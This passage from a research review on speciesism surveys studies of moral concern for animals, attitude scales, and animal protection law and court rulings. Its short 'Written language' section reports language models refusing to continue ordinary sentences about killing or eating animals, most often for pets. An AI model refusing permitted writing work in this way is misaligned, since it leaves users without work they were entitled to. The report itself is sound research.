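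Of these explanations, learned norms fit the evidence best, and people learn them partly by eating meat. McGuire, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *The development of humans' moral views of other animals*, similarly connect adults' human-centred judgments to the use of animals as a resource. A good test would compare children in cities with children who help herd, hunt or slaughter animals. If norms and practices are responsible, the second group should put humans first at an earlier age.

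The findings also count against the common view that children care first for their families and gradually extend their concern to strangers and animals. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue in *When development constricts our moral circle* that in several domains young children start with wider concern than older children and adults.

### Humans and pets around the world

The largest test of the preference for humans is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used it to collect 39.61 million decisions for *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). In each scenario a car was about to crash, and the visitor chose which of two groups it should spare. Some scenarios set humans against dogs and cats. Others concerned age, sex, fitness, social status or the number of lives. The researchers also varied at random whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

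Each preference was measured as a difference in probability. Young characters, for example, were 49 percentage points more likely to be saved than old ones, other things being equal. The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, the young over the old, and more lives over fewer. Respondents' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to any of the preferences, although more religious people favoured humans slightly more.

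The strength of the preference varied between regions. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their pattern of answers and found three clusters, which they labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the other two. The scores are standardised to compare countries with each other, so the Southern preference is not necessarily weak in absolute terms. The difference does mean that culture can change how far people put humans first, even if the preference itself is widespread.

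Awad and colleagues' participants chose to visit the site, and the researchers describe them as close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy" part of the population. Participants also had to choose one group and could not say that both mattered equally. The scenarios set ordinary people against ordinary pets, so they cannot separate species from mental capacity.

### How wide is the moral circle?

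In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022) also compared cultures by asking 6,665 people from 41 universities in 36 countries how much they cared about different beings. Participants placed 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals and plants, on a picture of concentric circles. Each entity scored from 3 points in the innermost circle to 0 outside all the circles, for a total between 0 and 90.

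The average was 45.93, and only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries. Moral circles are therefore unlikely to be much wider in some of these countries than in others, at least among students, who may be more alike across countries than the general populations are. Within countries, people who trusted others more tended to have wider circles.

But, as Kirkland and colleagues acknowledge, their analysis does not show which entities people care about. Someone who cares deeply about dolphins and not at all about foreigners can get the same total score as someone with the opposite priorities, and two countries with the same average might rank humans and animals quite differently. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues examine priorities more directly in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, using surveys of students and the general public in many countries, but they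 compare human outgroups with the natural world rather than with individual animals.

### Do people everywhere think humans have special minds?

People may put humans first because they believe human minds are unique. *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) tested how widespread that belief is. Local collaborators interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults in 33 urban and rural communities, in countries including Zambia, Peru, Syria, Indonesia and Germany. They asked whether animals have thoughts and whether animals have feelings. They then asked anyone who said yes whether animals think or feel as humans do.

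Most people said that animals have both thoughts and feelings. The researchers' statistical model gave a child of average age, nearly eleven, an 88% chance of saying yes for thoughts and a 97% chance for feelings. The answers for thoughts and feelings differed more when the question was whether they are the same as ours. Such a child had a 78% chance of saying that animals' thoughts are different from ours and a 9% chance of saying that they are the same. For feelings, the most likely answer was "the same", at 65%. Many four-year-olds already said that animals think differently, and this view did not change reliably with age.

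Neldner and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they write that people "universally" denied human-like thoughts to animals. In one rural community in the Republic of the Congo and another in Colombia, children of average age were more likely to say that animals' thoughts are the same as ours than different. The estimated chance of an adult saying that animals think differently was 80% in urban communities and 57% in rural ones. Communities were about evenly divided on whether adults would more often call animals' feelings "similar" to ours or "different". The estimates for any one community are rough because the study included only 190 adults across all the communities.

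The interviewers asked what animals are like, not how much they matter, so these results do not show that people everywhere rank humans higher. They also asked about "animals" in general, which might bring a dog to mind for one child and a snake for another. The results are still relevant to the sentience and cognitive capacity hypotheses. If people cared only about reasoning, the widespread belief that human thought is unique would lead people in most places to put humans first. If they cared only about feeling, we would expect much more concern for animals, since so many people think animals feel as we do.

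The age pattern suggests that believing that humans have unique thoughts is not enough to produce a strong preference for humans. Children seem to hold this belief by the age of four, but American, Spanish and Polish children of six and over still put humans first much less than adults do. However, Neldner and colleagues' sample included none of those three countries, so this compares different groups of children.

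### What Western samples leave open

The rescue experiments that separate species from capacity have been run only in the United States and, in the snowfall study, Spain. A Polish study found the age difference in a third country, but its participants chose between ordinary humans and ordinary animals, which does not separate species from capacity. The Polish researchers concluded that speciesism is acquired and "culturally universal". It is plausibly acquired, but results from the United States and Poland cannot establish that it is universal.

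Two studies with broader samples, the six-country ratings study and a survey of 20,996 people in 23 countries, could not compare humans with animals of equal mental capacity. The survey, described in Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors*, measured speciesism and belief in animal sentience by how far people agreed with general statements. Someone can agree that humans matter more for any of the reasons the experiments try to separate.

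There is reason to expect surprising results outside the West. Neldner and colleagues point out that many forager societies count some animals as persons, and that Hinduism and Buddhism emphasize the unity of humans and other animals more than the Abrahamic religions do. Someone who already thinks of a monkey as a kind of person may not find an equally clever monkey strange, and may have quite different reasons for choosing whom to save. The snowfall story could be told in such communities with little change, since it needs only a picture, two boats and an animal that people know.

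## Attitude scales, pets and food animals

Psychologists combine general statements like those in the 23-country survey into attitude scales, which measure speciesism as a trait that each person has to some degree. Researchers can then use the scores to check whether people who rank animals low also hold other prejudices, give less to animal charities or choose meat more often.

### The Speciesism Scale

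Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) developed the Speciesism Scale in *The Moral Standing of Animals*. They asked 1,108 Americans how far they agreed with 27 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Singer, Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise had commented on the proposed statements. Factor analysis separated statements about the standing and use of animals from statements about whether it is wrong to eat them. The correlation between the two groups was only −0.35, so objections to using animals, for example in circuses, are partly separate from objections to eating them.

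The researchers kept six statements from the first group. Two are general: that animals always matter less than people from a moral point of view, and that people are entitled to use animals in any way they like. The others are about keeping animals in circuses, trading them like possessions, doing medical experiments on them that we would not do on any human, and giving chimpanzees basic legal rights (reverse-scored). The average score was 3.64, a little below the midpoint, and scores varied widely. When 333 people answered the statements again four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.88, so the scale measures something more lasting than a mood.

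It is less clear that the scale measures speciesism as defined here. One of the original 27 statements was that some beings matter more than others "just because they belong to a certain species." The researchers dropped it because it overlapped with the statement that animals always count for less. That made statistical sense, but none of the remaining six statements gives a reason for ranking humans first. Someone who thinks humans matter more because they can reason could agree with all six. A high score is therefore evidence of moral anthropocentrism and of tolerance for using animals. Finding out whether species is the reason requires experiments like those with the equally clever chimpanzees.

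### Speciesism and other prejudices

Ryder modelled the word "speciesism" on "racism". Caviola and colleagues tested whether the two attitudes were correlated in 242 Americans. They also measured social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, using statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups."

| Trait | Correlation with speciesism | Same, with social dominance orientation held constant |
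|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation | 0.42 | |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Political conservatism | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |

The link between speciesism and racism disappears once social dominance orientation is held constant. Caviola and colleagues take this to mean that a general acceptance of hierarchy produces both attitudes, and conclude that speciesism is a psychological prejudice analogous to the others. The first claim is plausible, though correlations cannot establish causation. It does not fit well with a result from a separate sample of 140 people, in which speciesism was unrelated to negative attitudes towards disabled people (r = −0.04). A general prejudice should have affected those attitudes too.

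Whether speciesism is a prejudice depends on what "prejudice" means. If it means any negative attitude towards the members of a group, ranking pigs below people for being pigs is a prejudice, whatever it correlates with. If a prejudice has to be unjustified, no correlation can show that speciesism is one. People who like hierarchies may also be more in favour of parents' authority over children, but that would not make parental authority a prejudice. Nor would a correlation of zero show that speciesism is not a prejudice, because in a society where everybody was equally convinced of human superiority, scores would not vary and so could not correlate with anything. The correlations do count against the idea that people who rank animals low do so to save their concern for other humans, since these people tend to have less empathy for humans as well.

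### Donations and snacks

The same 140 people divided 100 points between two charities in each of three pairs, and the researchers donated $100 of their own money in proportion to the answers. In every pair, $10 would spare one individual pain and suffering for a day. Participants also rated each kind of individual from 0 to 100 for intelligence and for the capacity to feel pain and fear.

| Pair | Points given | Rated capacity to suffer | Rated intelligence |
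|---|---|---|---|
| Humans / animals | 67.9 / 32.1 | 96.9 / 84.2 | 87.8 / 39.7 |
| Severely mentally disabled humans / chimpanzees | 72.5 / 27.5 | 90.0 / 91.9 | 54.1 / 66.8 |
| Dogs / pigs | 68.6 / 31.4 | 91.3 / 87.1 | 55.1 / 51.4 |

The choice in the middle row was about pain, with no lives at stake as there were in the chimpanzee dilemmas. Participants thought the chimpanzees were cleverer than the disabled humans and could suffer about as much, but still gave the humans more than twice as many points. Concern for relieving pain evidently doesn't depend on sentience alone either. But participants could have had other reasons, such as sympathy for the patients' families, and they gave up nothing of their own when they allocated the points.

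Scores on the Speciesism Scale helped predict all three choices. After Caviola and colleagues controlled for participants' backgrounds, empathy, social dominance orientation and beliefs about minds, the scores explained a further 17% of the variation in the first choice and 7% in each of the others.

They then tested behaviour with 99 students at a British university. Each student could open one of two envelopes and give written feedback on the campaign inside, either for homeless shelters or for legal rights for chimpanzees. The 33 who chose the chimpanzees averaged 2.73 on the scale, compared with 3.31 for the rest. Each extra point on the scale roughly tripled the odds of choosing the homeless campaign. Students who took beef jerky or pork crackling when offered a snack at the end averaged 3.47, and those who took peanuts or rice crackers 2.98, but this difference was no longer significant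 after controlling for the other measures (p = 0.07). The students had filled in the scale shortly before, so some may have chosen to be consistent with their answers. The scale seems to predict choices between humans and animals, but the evidence that it predicts what people eat is weak.

### Several attitudes in one score

Schenk and colleagues object to forced choices and also to the way psychologists use the word "speciesism" on scales. The word can refer to ranking humans above animals, ranking some animals above others, or supporting practices that harm animals. Someone may believe that humans matter far more than animals and still hate animal circuses, and someone who loves animals may eat them every day. If one researcher measures rank and another measures support for circuses, both will report findings about speciesism, and those findings may conflict only because the researchers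 measured different things.

The Speciesism Scale mixes statements about rank with statements about practices, but people's answers to its six statements are consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.81). Scores also predicted donations to dogs over pigs, a choice none of the statements mentions. A common attitude therefore probably underlies the answers, though the total score can still misdescribe people like the man who hates circuses.

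Schenk and colleagues also argue that concrete statements mix values with factual beliefs. Someone who thinks circus elephants live well may accept circuses without giving an elephant's suffering less weight. To avoid this problem, Caviola and colleagues left out statements such as "A pig has a lower capacity to suffer than a dog." They kept some concrete statements because people often endorse a principle and then abandon it in particular cases.

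Schenk and colleagues prefer to ask about principles, for example whether it is wrong to let animals suffer for human gain. This avoids disputes about circuses but misclassifies utilitarians who would let either humans or animals suffer for a large enough benefit. They have to disagree with the principle, so they look speciesist despite treating the species alike. Caviola and colleagues' statement about medical experiments works better because it concerns experiments that we would not do on any human. Comparing how we treat humans and animals in this way seems the most promising way to improve the scales.

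### Dogs, pigs and rats

People draw lines between animals as well as between humans and animals. In the donation study, dogs got more than twice as many points as pigs. Participants rated dogs slightly higher for intelligence and the capacity to suffer, but a gap of about four points in a hundred can hardly justify giving dogs twice as much. The researchers adjusted for these ratings statistically, but nobody told participants that the dog and the pig had the same mind, as researchers did with the humans and chimpanzees.

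Affection is the obvious explanation for preferring pets to food animals. Caviola and Capraro's *Liking but Devaluing Animals* (2020) tested this explanation by telling some people to rely on their emotions and others to rely on reason. In one experiment, 508 Americans divided $100 between two charities. When the choice was between dogs and pigs, those told to rely on emotion gave dogs $74, and those told to rely on reason gave them $63. When it was between humans and animals, the emotion group gave humans $55 and the reason group gave them $73. Two further experiments, with 660 and 435 people, found the same pattern in dilemmas.

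Caviola and Capraro think people follow their likings when they rely on emotion and their beliefs about moral status when they rely on reason. In the donation experiment, people liked humans and animals about equally but thought humans should matter much more. They liked dogs far more than pigs but thought dogs should matter only slightly more. The last experiment supports this explanation for dogs but gives less support to it for humans. When the animals were chimpanzees, elephants and pigs, participants liked humans clearly more (5.45 on a scale where 4 means equally). They still favoured humans less when they relied on emotion than on reason, which liking does not fully explain.

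The instructions are also crude. Caviola and Capraro admit that participants may have given the answers they thought a rational or an emotional person would give. If so, the results show that Americans regard putting humans first as the reasonable view, whether or not they reached it by reasoning.

A Polish study reproduced only half of the pattern. In *The Impact of Emotional and Rational Thinking on Two Types of Speciesism*, Broncel, Trojan and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 499 people. Participants favoured dogs over other animals less when told to rely on reason, but their preference for humans did not change. Before exclusions, only 111 of the 248 people told to use reason said afterwards that reason had guided them. The sample was mostly women, and 97% had kept a pet, which may be why the average participant gave slightly more to dogs than to humans. Preferences for humans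 and for dogs were correlated at 0.39, so they are related but far from the same.

Broncel and colleagues' ratings of four animals, on scales from 1 to 5, show how far liking can separate moral status from perceived sentience.

| Animal | Capacity to suffer | Intelligence | Liking | Moral status | Share given to humans over this animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4.15 | 3.70 | 4.59 | 3.90 | 47% |
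| Bear | 4.00 | 3.30 | 3.86 | 3.49 | 56% |
| Fish | 3.45 | 2.42 | 3.46 | 3.05 | 70% |
| Rat | 3.80 | 3.46 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 71% |

Participants thought that rats suffer more than fish and are much cleverer, but gave rats lower moral status. Neither the sentience hypothesis nor the cognitive capacity hypothesis can explain that. Yet participants who attributed more suffering to rats also tended to give them higher moral status. Perceived sentience can therefore help to explain why some people care more about rats than others do, but not why rats rank below fish.

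### Denying minds to food animals

Most people who eat meat also say they care about animals, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. One way to ease it is to believe that the animals we eat do not have much of a mind. Bastian and colleagues tested this idea on Australian students in *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012). Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated two of those studies with 959 American meat-eaters in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024).

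In the first study, people rated the mental capacities of various animals, from gorillas to houseflies, and said whether they would eat them. They were less willing to eat the animals they rated as having more mind (r = −0.45, compared with −0.42 in the original study). The close agreement is reassuring, but the correlation is calculated from one average for each of only 32 animals, so the extra participants add little precision. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.69 to −0.12. The relationship also nearly disappears when people are compared instead of animals. Those who saw more mind in animals generally were scarcely less willing to eat them (r = −0.06).

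People may prefer to eat animals with simpler minds, so the second study varied an animal's fate. Participants read about a lamb and a cow, one of which would move to another paddock to graze while the other would go to an abattoir and become meat. They rated the mind of the animal bound for slaughter lower, at 4.66 on a seven-point scale against 4.81 for the grazing one. The effect was 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original study. Jacobs and colleagues describe a procedure in which everyone rated the grazing animal first, so part of this small drop might come from rating a second animal. However, reading one sentence about an unfamiliar animal's fate is a weak substitute for years of eating meat.

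Memory may add to the effect. In *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?*, Leach, Sutton and colleagues had people read the same kinds of facts about different animals. Half the facts suggested a mind (using a stick to get food) and half suggested the lack of one (failing to recognise itself in a mirror). In the first experiment, 254 British meat-eaters read about either dogs or pigs. Shortly afterwards, they remembered more of the facts that suggested a mind than of those that suggested the lack of one when the animal was a dog, but not when it was a pig. Vegetarians and vegans showed this bias for both companion and food animals. This study comes closer than the donation study to holding the two animals equal, because participants had matching evidence about each. Surprisingly, the difference among meat-eaters came at least as much from remembering dogs favourably as from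 remembering pigs unfavourably.

*Changing minds about minds* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found a bias against pigs in how people revise their beliefs. Participants said how likely it was that pigs have some capacity, such as empathy, and then saw a hint that they believed had a two-thirds chance of being right. By Bayes' theorem, a hint that pigs have empathy should double the odds, raising a 60% belief to 75%, and a hint that they don't should halve the odds, lowering it to about 43%. Participants changed their beliefs too little after hints that animals have minds and too much after hints that they don't. The bias was weaker when the hints were about humans.

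### Use and belief

These findings complicate the claim that concern follows sentience. In the rating studies, people cared more about beings they thought could feel more. But if using an animal for food lowers both its perceived capacity to feel and people's concern for it, the two will be correlated even where neither causes the other, and the correlations would overstate how much perceived sentience affects concern. *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors* (Kisley, 2026) reports that Americans with stronger beliefs in animal emotions more often said they avoided animal-tested products and animal competitions. Their beliefs may have led them to avoid these things, or avoiding them may have made the beliefs easier to hold.

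But people would have little reason to deny that the animals they eat have minds if they did not care about sentience. Someone who thought that only humans matter could grant pigs a rich emotional life and eat them anyway. So this research makes the rating studies a weaker measure of how much people care about sentience, but it supports the idea that most people do care.

The denial is also too small to explain the whole preference for humans. Even in the donation study, where people could have excused their choices by saying that pigs feel little, they rated pigs' capacity to suffer at 87 out of 100.

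### Laypeople and researchers

It is hard to tell whether ordinary beliefs about animal minds are mistaken, because the science is unsettled. But the idea that all vertebrates and many invertebrates have conscious experiences is far less controversial in science than it used to be, according to *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2024).

Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Animal emotions and consciousness*, surveyed 100 animal behaviour researchers, nearly half of them graduate students. Of these, 98% thought that most or all non-human primates have emotions, 89% thought so of other mammals, 78% of birds and 53% of fish. Fewer attributed consciousness to these animals (73% for mammals other than primates, for example), but the survey defined consciousness as awareness of one's own existence, which is more demanding than sentience. The researchers volunteered, and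 those interested in animal emotions may have been more likely to do so.

These answers broadly match the public's high ratings of mammals, but the questions were too different for a close comparison. *Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals* (Jaeger, Leach and Zipple, 2025) directly compares 100 researchers with a representative sample of 444 Americans.

Expert opinion is an imperfect standard. In Zipple and colleagues' survey, 81% of the researchers said that an animal need not be closely related to humans to have emotions, but 68% said that relatedness had influenced their answers. The less confident they were about a group of animals, the fewer of its members they credited with emotions, and average confidence accounted for 92% of the variation between groups. Their doubts about fish and insects may therefore reflect a shortage of evidence more than evidence that these animals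 feel nothing.

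## Where laws, research rules and written language draw the line

Laws and research rules are another kind of evidence about whether societies' moral concern follows species or sentience, because lawmakers have to state whom a law protects. Lawmakers who acted on sentience alone would protect every creature that can suffer, while those who acted on species alone would protect every human being and no other animals. But lawmakers also listen to farmers and laboratories, inherit old categories such as property, and prefer rules that officials can apply without testing anyone's mental capacities. They may therefore base a rule on species even if they don't think species matters in itself.

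### The human family

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) recognises the equal rights of "all members of the human family". Article 1 describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience", which is not true of newborn babies, but the drafters did not make anyone's rights depend on it. This wording fits the species hypothesis and the typical capacity hypothesis equally well, since a drafter could have thought that babies have rights because they belong to a species whose members normally reason. It is weak evidence about animals, because the drafters were responding to a regime that had murdered people it classed as inferior. They wanted to include every human and were not deciding whether to exclude other animals.

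Research rules are more informative because they cover people who lack a research subject's usual protection, the ability to refuse. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential. Taken literally, it rules out all research on babies and on adults with severe dementia. Later rules allow such research within tight limits. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, researchers may include people who cannot consent in a study not expected to benefit them only if the study aims to help the group they belong to, could not be done with people able to consent, and involves minimal risk and burden.

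Research rules give extra protection to people who cannot consent, but they do not treat a mouse's inability to consent as a reason to limit the risk to it. The Nuremberg judges told doctors to use the results of animal experiments in designing experiments on humans. The cognitive capacity hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite of these rules, which set the strictest limits for the people with the weakest abilities. Sentience does not explain the difference either, because mice feel pain and the rules also protect patients who are permanently unconscious. Still, someone who gave no weight to species might want the same limits, because babies have parents and doctors have a record of abusing patients who could not object.

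### Rats, octopuses and lobsters

In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act sets standards of care for animals in laboratories and zoos. Congress passed the original law in 1966, after press reports that dealers were stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. The Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and other warm-blooded animals, but not rats, mice and birds bred for research or farm animals raised for food.

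None of the four hypotheses explains why a laboratory hamster counts as an animal and the rat in the next cage does not. The line does not even follow species, since the Act covers a wild rat that researchers have trapped. Its origin is largely practical. The Department of Agriculture had long left these animals out of its regulations. In 2000 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start writing rules for them, but research institutions objected to the cost, and in 2002 Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act. Rats and mice are the great majority of laboratory mammals, so inspecting their housing would have been expensive. The exclusion says a lot about what laboratories wanted and very little about whether anyone thought that rats cannot feel. (Laboratories that take federal health funding must follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates, so many of these rats do have some protection.)

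European lawmakers have followed the evidence of sentience more closely. The European Union's 2010 directive on animal experiments covers all vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Its drafters included cephalopods because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain, suffering and distress. When researchers have a choice of methods, they must prefer those that use the animals with the least capacity for such experiences.

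The United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid due regard to how their policies affect animals as sentient beings. The government's bill at first covered only vertebrates. Ministers added cephalopods and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters, after the philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed more than 300 scientific studies for the government and recommended that the law treat both groups as sentient.

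| Animal | US Animal Welfare Act | EU directive on experiments | UK Sentience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Mouse bred for research | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fish | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Octopus | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lobster | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Honeybee | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

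Evidence about feeling moved the boundary in both European cases, which supports the idea that societies sometimes act on sentience. However, the British Act bans nothing that anyone does to a lobster and only obliges ministers to respond to the committee's reports. Its definition of an animal begins with any vertebrate "other than homo sapiens", so even the law that goes furthest in following sentience starts by setting humans apart. The EU directive covers octopuses because of their sentience, but it gives great apes stronger protection, allowing researchers to use them only in exceptional cases. Its drafters justified this by the apes' closeness to humans and their advanced social and behavioural skills.

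### Chimpanzees and legal duties

In a series of American cases, judges have had to explain why a baby has a right to liberty that a chimpanzee lacks. The cases concern habeas corpus, a court order that makes a jailer justify holding someone. Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a non-profit organisation, has sought this order on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants so that the animals can be moved to sanctuaries. Its lawyers argue mainly from cognitive capacity, describing the animals as autonomous (able to direct their own behaviour), self-aware and able to remember and plan. They do not claim the right for every animal that can suffer.

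Tommy was a chimpanzee kept by his owners in Gloversville, New York. One of his lawyers was Steven Wise, the legal scholar who later commented on the draft Speciesism Scale. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Peters (2014) wrote for a unanimous panel of five judges that Tommy was not a legal person because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. The panel reasoned that rights come from a social contract, in which society grants them to those who accept responsibilities in return. Corporations can be legal persons because they bear duties too.

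Babies cannot bear duties either. Peters wrote in a footnote that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility." This is a legal version of the typical capacity view, because the baby gets its right from what humans in general can do. Peters gave no argument for counting the abilities of others in a baby's favour, though that step needed one most.

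The Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned again for Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko, with new testimony from Jane Goodall and other experts that chimpanzees do carry out duties among themselves. In 2017 Webber, writing for the court in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, rejected the petitions as repeats that offered no new ground. The court also considered the argument that infants cannot understand duties and a comatose person "lacks sentience", yet both have rights. It replied that they are "still human beings, members of the human community". Here the judges relied on membership in the human community rather than on individual or typical abilities.

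When New York's highest court declined to hear an appeal in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, Judge Fahey (2018) agreed on procedural grounds but thought the lower courts' reasoning was wrong. He pointed out that nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant child or a parent with dementia, so the lower courts' appeal to duties did not explain the refusal, which rested on species alone. Fahey accepted that all human beings have intrinsic dignity and asked whether chimpanzees might have a right to liberty as well. The answer, he wrote, would depend on "the intrinsic nature of chimpanzees as a species". This test also judges individuals by their kind, so a chimpanzee with severe brain damage would presumably share whatever right the others had.

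### Happy

The same court took up the question in 2022, in the case of Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. It refused a writ of habeas corpus by five votes to two. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority that the writ protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law," and that autonomy, intelligence and emotion do not qualify anyone for it.

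Writing for the majority, DiFiore called animals "unquestionably" sentient and listed New York's laws against torturing, neglecting and abandoning them. In the majority's view, sentience justifies protecting animals from cruelty but does not give them a right to liberty. DiFiore also cited a state law that defines an animal as "every living creature except a human being" as evidence that the legislature had always distinguished animals from humans.

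Much of the opinion is about consequences. DiFiore argued that a ruling for Happy would threaten property rights, farming, medical research and pet ownership. If elephants qualified, she asked, what about dolphins and dogs, or the cows, pigs and chickens that farmers confine far more tightly than the zoo confined Happy? Some of these are good reasons for judges to stay out of the matter, but none is a reason to think that a pig's liberty matters less than a person's, so this part of the ruling is not evidence for a moral criterion.

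DiFiore also repeated the argument from duties, adding that animals can bear them "neither individually nor collectively". Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, answered that this confuses those who can confer rights with those who can hold them. He argued that animals already hold some rights, since a federal law against capturing eagles gives eagles a right not to be captured. If rights did require duties, children and profoundly disabled adults would have none. Their being human would not change this, because a social contract cannot bind people merely because they belong to the same species as those who agreed to it. Wilson thought we give children and disabled people rights because we want to, whatever our motive, and could do the same for elephants. He added that judges had once used the writ to free enslaved people whom the law classed as property, a comparison DiFiore called "odious".

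Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, called the majority's main argument circular because it gave humans the right for being human and denied it to elephants for not being human. The argument is not circular as a description of existing law, since a legal right can belong to any class the law names. But the majority accepted that courts, not the legislature, define the scope of this writ, so it needed to give a reason for limiting the writ to humans, and on this point Rivera's argument is stronger.

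The dissenters still treated humans differently, since an elephant would have to qualify for the writ by its abilities and a human has it by birth. Rivera would open the writ to autonomous animals, while people with cognitive disabilities keep it whether or not they are autonomous. Wilson held that humans should have greater rights than elephants, "if only because we make the rules." DiFiore objected to testing animals for intelligence when nobody may apply such a test to humans. Participants in the chimpanzee dilemmas also applied intelligence unevenly, giving it more weight among chimpanzees than among people.

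### Rulings since 2025

Later American judges have mostly relied on the wording of statutes. In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled on a petition to move five elderly elephants from the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. Berkenkotter (2025) wrote the opinion in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* for all six participating justices. Colorado's statute gives the remedy to "any person", a word that elsewhere in state law includes corporations and trusts. The justices used the dictionary definition, "a human being", and concluded that legislators would have said so if they had meant to include elephants. They also noted that the petition sought only to move the elephants from one kind of confinement to another.

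Berkenkotter did not discuss infants or incapacitated adults, and had little need to, because she wrote that the protection comes from being a person, not from passing "some type of autonomous capacity test". Her reasoning therefore protects every human, but she did not explain why humans are the right class to protect. She was frank about this, and stressed that the narrow legal question had nothing to do with the justices' regard for "these majestic animals".

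A Pennsylvania appeals court followed the same reasoning on 5 October 2026, in a case about five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh Zoo. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, adopted the opinion of the trial judge, Mary McGinley, who had also relied on the statute and on dictionaries and left the matter to the legislature. The order sets no precedent, contains no dissent, and does not mention infants or incapacitated adults. Kunselman added her own argument that the elephants are chattels, and "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." Wilson's example of the enslaved people directly counters this argument, since it shows that being property has not always kept a captive from the writ.

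In Michigan the Nonhuman Rights Project sued over seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo. In October 2025 an appeals panel unanimously held that they are not persons for this purpose, after what the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2025) describes as a historical analysis of the writ. On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal. Its order, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), explains in one sentence that the justices were not persuaded they should review the questions. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. According to Coleman's *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees* (2026), she would have taken the case because of scientific evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn." Four of those verbs are about feeling, so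 her dissent appeals to sentience more openly than the petitions usually do. A refusal to hear a case does not settle its merits, as Fahey had said of Tommy's.

Hawaii's courts have so far also ruled against the Nonhuman Rights Project in the case of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. The state's Supreme Court heard the appeal on 9 November 2026. According to *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026), the group's lawyers were asking only for a hearing on whether the elephants could leave their 1.5-acre enclosure for a sanctuary. Fahey, now a retired judge, supported their request in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026).

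Judges elsewhere have sometimes decided differently. Wilson cites an Argentine court that granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia in 2016 and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil, and a court in Islamabad that ordered an elephant's transfer in 2020. He also cites a Colombian ruling in favour of a bear, but the country's Constitutional Court rejected that claim in 2020. No court in the United States has yet granted an animal habeas corpus.

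### Written language

People also rank species in what they write, and language models learn from that writing. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models reproduce the ranking. The researchers gave 17 models, released between 2022 and 2025, 1,003 statements such as praise for a pigskin jacket, and asked whether each was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average the models classed 86% as speciesist but only 34% as wrong. The researchers also asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. Most of the four usually did so when the animals were pigs, cows or chickens, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71% of these sentences. When the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins, the models refused 95% of the time on average. Several models were also given the Speciesism Scale and the rescue dilemmas.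 In the sinking-boat dilemmas they nearly always saved one person over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, although they were neutral between humans and equally able chimpanzees.

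## The argument for grounding moral status in sentience

Philosophers who ground moral status in sentience hold that a being matters morally if and only if it is sentient. They think it is a mistake to give extra weight to being human, as most people do. They argue for their view by connecting suffering with interests and by ruling out rival grounds such as reason and language.

### From suffering to interests

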